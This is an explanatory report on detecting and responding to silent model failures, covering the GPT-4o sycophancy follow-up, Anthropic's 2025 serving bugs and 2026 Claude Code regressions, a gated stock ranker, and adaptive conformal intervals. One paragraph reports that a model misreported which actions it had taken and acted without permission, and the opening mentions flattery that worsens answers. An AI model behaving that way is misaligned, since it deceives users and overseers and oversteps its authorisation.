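A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely, and flattery can increase approval while making the answers worse. A random audit that used thumbs-up ratings as the true answers would have the same problem. An audit needs a definition of a good answer that doesn't depend on whether the user liked it.

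OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release over the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is consistent with the promise from 2025, but doesn't show that the sycophancy incident led to the cancellation.

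### The three Claude bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The models themselves had not changed. Each fault had a single cause, but affected only some requests:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. After a routine change in how the systems distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
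- On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of server began to corrupt some answers, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into English text.
- New code released at about the same time triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the hardware. The system then sometimes dropped the most probable next token.

Benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all missed these faults. Anthropic says its tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault could disrupt an answer without changing its final score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

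Users began reporting the problem in early August, but their reports at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The three faults caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports didn't point to any one cause.

A general audit would also have struggled to detect the first fault while it affected few requests. Suppose 5% of answers are normally wrong, and that the fault made every answer it affected wrong, which surely exaggerates its effect. When it affected 0.8% of requests, it would have raised the overall error rate from 5% to 5.8%, and detecting that increase with the reliability used above would take about 15,000 checks. When it affected 16% of requests, the error rate would have been about 20%, and 74 checks would be enough. Sampling answers separately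 from each type of server could have revealed the early fault with far fewer checks, because the healthy servers' results would not have diluted its effects.

Initially, only 0.8% of reference cases sent through the normal route would have reached the wrong servers, so a set of 100 independent cases would have had only a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted case. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, planned better tools for investigating user reports, and developed more sensitive tests that it planned to run continuously on its live systems. The calculation suggests that these continuous tests should send cases to every type of server.

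### The Claude Code changes of spring 2026

A similar case followed in March and April 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Released | Withdrawn or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster | 4 March | 7 April |
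| Deleted old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, but because of a bug kept deleting it on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| Told the model to keep its messages very short | 16 April | 20 April |

The first change was made deliberately after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users later said they preferred the better results. The second was a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

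The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. If this drop means failures rose from 20% to 23%, a random audit would need about 3,300 answers to detect it reliably. Comparing the old and new instructions on the same questions can require fewer answers, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

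User feedback again revealed the problems, and specific examples that engineers could reproduce helped most. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation or reproduce the problems in its own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that by the time Anthropic published its explanation, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

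Reference cases would have helped only if they matched the conditions in which the faults appeared. The faults did not affect developers' direct access to the models, so cases sent that way would have shown nothing wrong. Cases run through Claude Code would still have missed the second fault if each began a new session, because that fault appeared only after an hour of inactivity. To catch it, a case would have had to include that hour and several further turns.

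Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on every change to the model's instructions. It also said it would gradually release changes that might make answers worse. A gradual release lets a team compare users with and without the change on the same day, which separates the effect of the change from anything else that affects both groups equally.

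## Acting on a warning and judging whether the monitor helps

When a monitor raises an alarm, somebody has to decide what to do with the model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, and the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert. A team can also set a two-level rule in advance. The first level is a gate that determines whether the model is used at all in a given period. While the gate is open, the per-input scores determine which predictions to trust less. In a hospital, the gate would determine whether the model reads scans this week, and the scores would determine which of those scans a radiologist reads again.

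### The two-level rule for the stock ranker

Sanderink tested such a rule on the stock ranker. The gate uses the health index described earlier, which mostly reflects how well past rankings turned out, rescaled so that an index of 0.3 becomes a gate score of 0 and an index of 0.7 becomes a score of 1. The rule has three steps:

1. If the gate score is below 0.2, hold cash.
2. Otherwise, buy the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest, with less money in volatile stocks.
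3. Cut by 30% every position among the 15% of stocks with the highest uncertainty scores that day.

The third step is a mild precaution. On an average day, the riskiest 15% are about 13 of 84 stocks, and even if the portfolio held all 13, its total exposure would fall by only about a fifth. The gate is more drastic and closes easily. A score of 0.2 corresponds to an index of 0.38. The index reaches that level when the average of past outcomes is half a standard deviation below its usual level and the other signals are normal. If that average followed a bell curve, it would fall below this point on 31% of days without any lasting change in the ranker's skill.

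Sizing every position by its uncertainty, with less money in riskier stocks, would shrink the positions at the two ends of the ranking, where the portfolio earns its money. The uncertainty score rises with the strength of the ranker's signal, and Sanderink found a median daily correlation of 0.616 between them. This happens because predictions at the ends of the ranking have more room to be wrong. If returns were random, a stock ranked at the very top would miss its predicted rank by 50 percentile points on average, and a stock in the middle by only 25. Sizing in inverse proportion to this error would give the top stock half the weight of the middle one, even though the ranker has no less information about it.

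The evidence that sizing by uncertainty hurts performance is less consistent than the argument that it does. For a second ranker, it lowered the Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation, scaled to a year) from 0.622 to 0.430. For the main ranker, Sanderink also tried removing the part of the uncertainty score that signal strength explains and sizing by the rest. The text of the earlier paper says this did worse than sizing by volatility, but the results table in both papers shows it did better, with a ratio of 1.987 against 1.886. So there is a good case against sizing by the raw score, but not against every corrected version.

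### How often the gate was right

Sanderink counts a day as good if the latest ranking with a known outcome had a positive correlation with returns.

| | Good days | Bad days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open (traded) | 937 | 234 | 1,171 |
| Gate closed (sat out) | 527 | 520 | 1,047 |
| Total | 1,464 | 754 | 2,218 |

The gate raised the share of good days from 66% of all days to 80% of traded days. But it was also closed on 47% of days, and about half of those were good. It blocked trading on 69% of the bad days and 36% of the good ones. The later paper mistakenly calls the 80% "bad-day precision". That term means the share of closed days that were bad, which was only 50%.

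Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm the model does on a bad day relative to its benefit on a good day. Suppose using the model gains 1 unit on a good day and loses *c* units on a bad day. Compared with always using the model, the gate avoids a loss of 520 × *c* and gives up a gain of 527, so it helps if *c* is above about 1.01. Compared with never using the model, it gains 937 and loses 234 × *c*, so it helps if *c* is below about 4. If *c* is 10, a hospital would do better to drop a model with these counts or find a better gate.

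These counts make the gate look better than it is, because they are based on a ranking about a month older than the one the portfolio would trade. For today's ranking, the gate score's AUROC is 0.507, so the share of good days among traded days would hardly differ from 66%. The label for today's ranking is noisy, but nobody has shown that the 80% holds for the rankings in the portfolio.

### What the gate cost

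Sanderink simulated several versions of the portfolio over 90 months. The last column is the largest fall from a peak during the 2024 crisis.

| Version | Sharpe, all months | Sharpe, to 2023 | Sharpe, holdout | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal weights | 2.730 | 3.107 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| No gate, volatility weights | 2.614 | 2.991 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal weights | 1.928 | 2.039 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
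| Gate, volatility weights | 1.886 | 1.971 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, volatility weights, 30% cut | 1.877 | 1.928 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

The full rule reduced the largest fall from 7.4% to 6.7%, but it also lowered the Sharpe ratio from 2.730 to 1.877. Most of the protection came from the per-stock cut. The gate did not reduce the fall with equal weights. With volatility weights, the gate reduced it by 0.4 points, and the per-stock cut reduced it by another 1.7 points.

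A gate that opened at random in 53% of months, matching the share of days on which the real gate opened, would lower a Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to about 1.74, because idle months earn nothing and make returns less even. The real gate reached 1.928 with equal weights, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size between the two gates over 90 months.

The gate also reacted late. In March 2024, the rankings' correlation with returns was already −0.112, but the health index was still 0.495, well above the level at which the gate closes. The gate score fell to 0.122 in April and to about zero in May.

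The holdout figures in this table cover five months, although the earlier paper gives 14. The simulation ends in May 2024, so the largest fall is based on three monthly returns, from March to May. In a longer record for a similar portfolio, the 2024 decline reached its lowest point in July, at 16.6% below the peak. The comparison of 7.4% with 6.7% therefore ends before the worst of the crisis. The gate was closed by then, so it may have prevented losses that the table leaves out.

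Sanderink prefers a gate that is either open or closed to one that reduces positions gradually. The gradual version cut the crisis loss by about 60%, but its Sharpe ratio in the holdout was −0.34, compared with 0.925 for the full rule. However, the plain open-or-closed gate had a ratio of −0.322, so the comparison depends heavily on how each version sizes its positions, and five months of data are too few to show which gate is better.

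### The case for paying this price

Sanderink defends the gate by arguing that it is meant to detect whether the ranker works, and that a portfolio can make money even when the ranker doesn't work, as happened in 2024. On this view, the return lost by sitting out is like an insurance premium paid to avoid depending on luck. Sitting out also costs less in a fund with several models, because the money can go to another model instead of being held as cash.

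Luck in 2024 cannot explain why the gate hurt performance in earlier years, when the ranker did have skill. Through 2023, the gate with equal weights lowered the Sharpe ratio from 3.107 to 2.039, a larger drop than over the whole record. It also isn't clear that the 2024 profits were luck. Sanderink drew 5,000 random portfolios of ten stocks on each side over the 14-month holdout, and only 43 did as well as the ranker's. The ranker may have kept some skill for the stocks it ranked highest and lowest, the only ones the portfolio holds, while losing it for the rest. If so, the gate monitors the wrong quantity for this portfolio.

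The argument about other models is reasonable but untested, since neither paper simulates moving the money to a second strategy. For the argument to hold, that strategy would have to earn more than the ranker would have earned on the same days.

In Sanderink's simulation, the portfolio without a gate earned about 87% a year, but hindsight in the choice of stocks probably inflated that return. With lower returns, sitting out would have cost less, which is a point in the gate's favour. Even so, for a fund that holds only this portfolio, trading without the gate looks better in the simulation.

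### Eight market periods

Sanderink also compared the gate over eight periods with the VIX rule, which stops trading when expected market volatility is high. A rule is right for a period if it trades and the ranker's average correlation in that period is positive, or if it stops trading and the average is negative.

| Period | Average correlation | Average gate score | Days sat out | Gate | VIX rule |
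|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.088 | 0.323 | 62% | right | right |
| 2019 | 0.122 | 0.566 | 15% | right | wrong |
| June–December 2020 | 0.062 | 0.375 | 47% | right | right |
| January–September 2021 | −0.040 | 0.210 | 73% | wrong | right |
| January–June 2022 | −0.024 | 0.077 | 86% | right | right |
| January–June 2023 | 0.104 | 0.486 | 11% | right | wrong |
| July–December 2023 | 0.034 | 0.381 | 40% | right | wrong |
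| March–July 2024 | −0.013 | 0.123 | 76% | right | right |

The gate is right in seven periods. The VIX rule is right in five, which is no more than trading all the time would get right.

The gate's verdict depends on its average score, while the VIX rule's verdict depends on whether it stopped trading on more than half of the days. By the VIX rule's standard, the gate would be right in 2021, when it stopped trading on 73% of days, and wrong in 2018, a good year in which it stopped trading on 62%. Its total would still be seven.

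Seven against five is weak evidence, because the rules disagree in only four periods and the gate is right in three of them. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the gate would have a 31% chance of winning at least three. The test is also easy for a slow monitor, because each period lasts at least five months, which gives an average of recent results time to reflect the ranker's current performance. The verdict doesn't show how much money the portfolio lost in the meantime.

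### Falling back on a simpler model or on people

When a model's users still need answers, cash is a poor substitute for it, but they may have a simpler model or a human expert to turn to.

Suppose the team in world B has a simple backup model that is wrong on 20% of answers every day. Switching to it after an alarm lowers the expected error rate only if the chance of a bad day is above 30%, because at 30% the main model's expected error rate is also 20% (0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 5%). The next table assumes that each alarm comes before anyone uses the day's answers.

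| Monitor | Alarms that are correct | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, main model always on | – | 10% |
| Audit of ten answers, alarm at three errors | 90% | 6.8% |
| Weak detector (catches 70% of bad days, false alarms on 60% of good ones) | 11% | 15.7% |
| None, backup always on | – | 20% |

The backup removes about a third of the errors when paired with the audit, but with the weak detector it makes the service worse than having no monitor. A backup also has to work when the main model fails. The second stock ranker would have been a disappointing backup because it did poorly in the holdout too.

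Human review works best when the team checks more answers after an alarm. In world B, every answer has the same uncertainty score, so checking 20 of the 100 daily answers finds about 20% of the errors. Suppose the team instead checks ten answers a day and reviews the other 90 only after an alarm. Over 1,000 days, it would check about 19,700 answers rather than 20,000, but find about 5,900 of the 10,000 errors instead of 2,000. This schedule is harder to staff, because reviewers must check all 100 answers on days with an alarm. They must also be able to judge the answers when conditions have changed. In the first weeks of COVID-19, doctors could not be sure they could do this.

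### Retraining

Retraining can repair a model if the new conditions last and the team has enough outcomes from them. It cannot help in world B, where bad days come without warning. It can also be too slow. Sanderink's ranker lost most of its skill in 2024 despite monthly retraining. Its training data ended 90 trading days before its predictions, so retraining could not use data from new conditions until more than four months after they began.

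In a live trial in spring 2026, Sanderink replaced the ranker three times within four weeks. Drift alarms and poor results prompted some of the changes, and a bug that had left two features without values prompted another. The version introduced on 30 March did not prevent the failure that followed the tariff announcement a few days later. The gate score never fell below 0.2 in that episode. However, a separate rule cut positions to about 15% of their normal size on 13 April, after severe input drift and only one good week in four.

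In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested retraining on a larger set of tasks. Eight models predicted details of supply-chain orders, such as payment terms. Each model returned a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, used data from February to July 2020 to set how large the label sets should be, and tested the models on later data.

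The share of sets that included the right label fell by only 0.1 percentage points for one task and by 77.1 points for another. Three of the eight tasks lost more than 70 points. Standard drift tests detected a change in all eight, but the size of the measured drift had almost no relation to the size of the drop. On the worst tasks, the models became more confident as they failed, so an alarm for low average confidence would not have gone off.

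Retraining recovered about 19 points of coverage, but that result comes from a single run and is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.11). The pandemic may not have caused all of the damage, because the tasks that failed worst relied on transaction identifiers, and later data would contain new identifiers in any year.

Lee found one sign that was visible before the failure. Coverage tended to fall more when a model relied heavily on a single feature, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks (95% interval 0.30 to 1.00). The pattern held for gradient-boosted trees, the type of model Sanderink uses, but much less for neural networks. A team could use a model's reliance on a single feature to decide which models to monitor most closely.

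### Widening all the prediction intervals

A team can also keep the model and report more uncertainty about everything it predicts. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a way to do this automatically. Ordinary conformal prediction aims for a fixed miss rate, such as 10%. The adaptive method changes this aim after each outcome:

*α*(*t* + 1) = *α*(*t*) + *γ* × (*α* − miss(*t*))

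Here *α* is the miss rate the team wants, *α*(*t*) is the current setting, and miss(*t*) is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. The step size *γ*, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005, controls how fast the method reacts. With that step size and a target of 10%, every miss lowers the setting by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and every hit raises it by 0.05 points. Ten misses in a row bring the setting from 10% to 5.5%. After 23, it is below zero, and the method returns an infinitely wide interval.

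In the long run, the miss rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. The proof is short. Adding up all the updates over *T* steps and rearranging gives:

average miss rate − *α* = (*α*(1) − *α*(*T* + 1)) / (*T* × *γ*)

The setting can never go far below 0 or above 1, because an infinitely wide interval never misses and an empty one always does, so the right-hand side shrinks as *T* grows. With the values above, the gap is at most 181/*T*, which is 10 percentage points after 1,810 outcomes and 1 point after 18,100. At one outcome per trading day, collecting that many takes about 7 years and 72 years, respectively. The gap is usually much smaller than this worst case.

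Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility. Intervals with a fixed setting failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones kept their coverage close to 90%. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so the test could miss a short failure. A month in which every interval missed would lower the average by only about 4 percentage points. Their guarantee for shorter periods needs stronger assumptions, such as a known shift size. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes those assumptions and adapts to shifts whose size changes over time.

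The method reacts to outcomes, so it has the same delay as any outcome monitor. If bad days come at random, as in world B, the intervals widen after a bad day and are too narrow again on the next bad day.

Making one update per prediction can also move the setting too far when many predictions share a failure. Suppose intervals miss 5% of outcomes on good days and 55% on bad ones, and the team makes 100 predictions a day, with one update for each. A single bad day then lowers the setting by 22.5 points, from 10% to below zero, and the next day's intervals are infinitely wide. Making one update per day, based on that day's share of misses, avoids this.

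Wide intervals can achieve their stated coverage and still be of little use. In Lee's study, the adaptive method restored coverage, but the label sets became much less informative. A set that lists every possible payment term always contains the right one. It misleads the user less than a narrow set that is usually wrong, but it leaves the whole decision to them.

Correct coverage doesn't show that a model works, either. Sanderink built 90% intervals for the distance between a stock's predicted and actual rank. They covered 89.9% of outcomes through 2023 and 90.6% in the holdout, when the ranker had lost most of its skill. Coverage held because this distance barely changes when skill disappears, so the adaptive method would have made almost no correction.

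### Counting failures instead of days

Judging whether a monitor helps requires many failures, and most records contain few. Sanderink's 2,218 days amount to only about 111 independent observations because their 20-day outcomes overlap, and the 284 days of the holdout amount to about 14. Each of these observations is a 20-day stretch that may not include a failure, and the ranker failed in only three of the eight market periods.

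A monitor that catches every failure in a short record may still be unreliable. The table shows how low its true detection rate could be while still giving it a 5% chance of catching them all.

| Independent failures, all caught | Detection rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A block bootstrap gives a margin of error that allows for overlapping outcomes. It cuts the record into blocks of consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the old one, and recomputes the result. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Sanderink used 20-day blocks and found a holdout AUROC of 0.750 for the health index (interval 0.624 to 0.845) and 0.504 for the VIX (interval 0.349 to 0.648). The two intervals overlap, so the holdout alone doesn't establish which signal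 is better.

The blocks should be at least as long as the conditions that cause failures last. 20-day blocks split a five-month failure into about five pieces and treat them as separate events, which probably makes these intervals too narrow. Longer blocks would be more realistic, but the holdout would contain only two or three of them.

### A checklist for judging a monitor

1. Decide in advance what counts as help. Sanderink required a Sharpe ratio of at least 1.5 in the holdout, but only for the portfolio without a gate. The gated one, at 0.925, would have failed. It had to pass tests of how well the gate classified days and periods, which can succeed while the portfolio earns less.
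2. Fix the threshold before looking at the test data. The gate's one error among the eight periods came in 2021, when its average score was 0.210 and the threshold 0.2. Any threshold from 0.22 to 0.32 would have given a perfect result. Sanderink kept the threshold set on data up to 2023, but someone choosing it afterwards could easily have reported eight out of eight.
3. Compare the monitor with simple alternatives, including no monitor and a gate that closes at random equally often. Check that the alternatives can produce different results. Sanderink compared the gate with a rule that multiplied every stock's score by the same number each day. This cannot change the order of the stocks, so the portfolio was bound to be identical, as the later paper acknowledges.
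4. Look for hindsight in the choice of data. Sanderink's list of AI stocks favours a ranker that stays invested. Gibbs and Candès also selected their examples, showing the four of 12 stocks on which fixed intervals clearly failed, but they disclosed this and reported the results for the others.
5. Count independent failures and use blocks of time for the margin of error.
6. Rehearse the response with simulated shared shocks.

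To rehearse, a team can take an old record and corrupt the outcomes from a random date onwards, leaving the inputs unchanged. For the stock ranker, this could mean shuffling each day's returns among the stocks. The ranker then has no skill, but the market and the features look the same as before.

By the averaging rule, if the ranker's average correlation starts at 0.09 and other signals stay normal, the gate should close about 41 trading days after the shuffling begins. The first 20 of those days pass before any spoiled outcome arrives. After a long failure, the gate should take about 62 trading days to reopen. Real delays will vary, and repeating the rehearsal from many dates shows by how much.

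The rehearsal should test the people and the backup as well as the statistics. The team can check who receives the alarm on a weekend, whether the backup starts, and how long it takes to restore an earlier version of the model. A hospital can do this with a copy of its system and last year's scans, without risk to patients.
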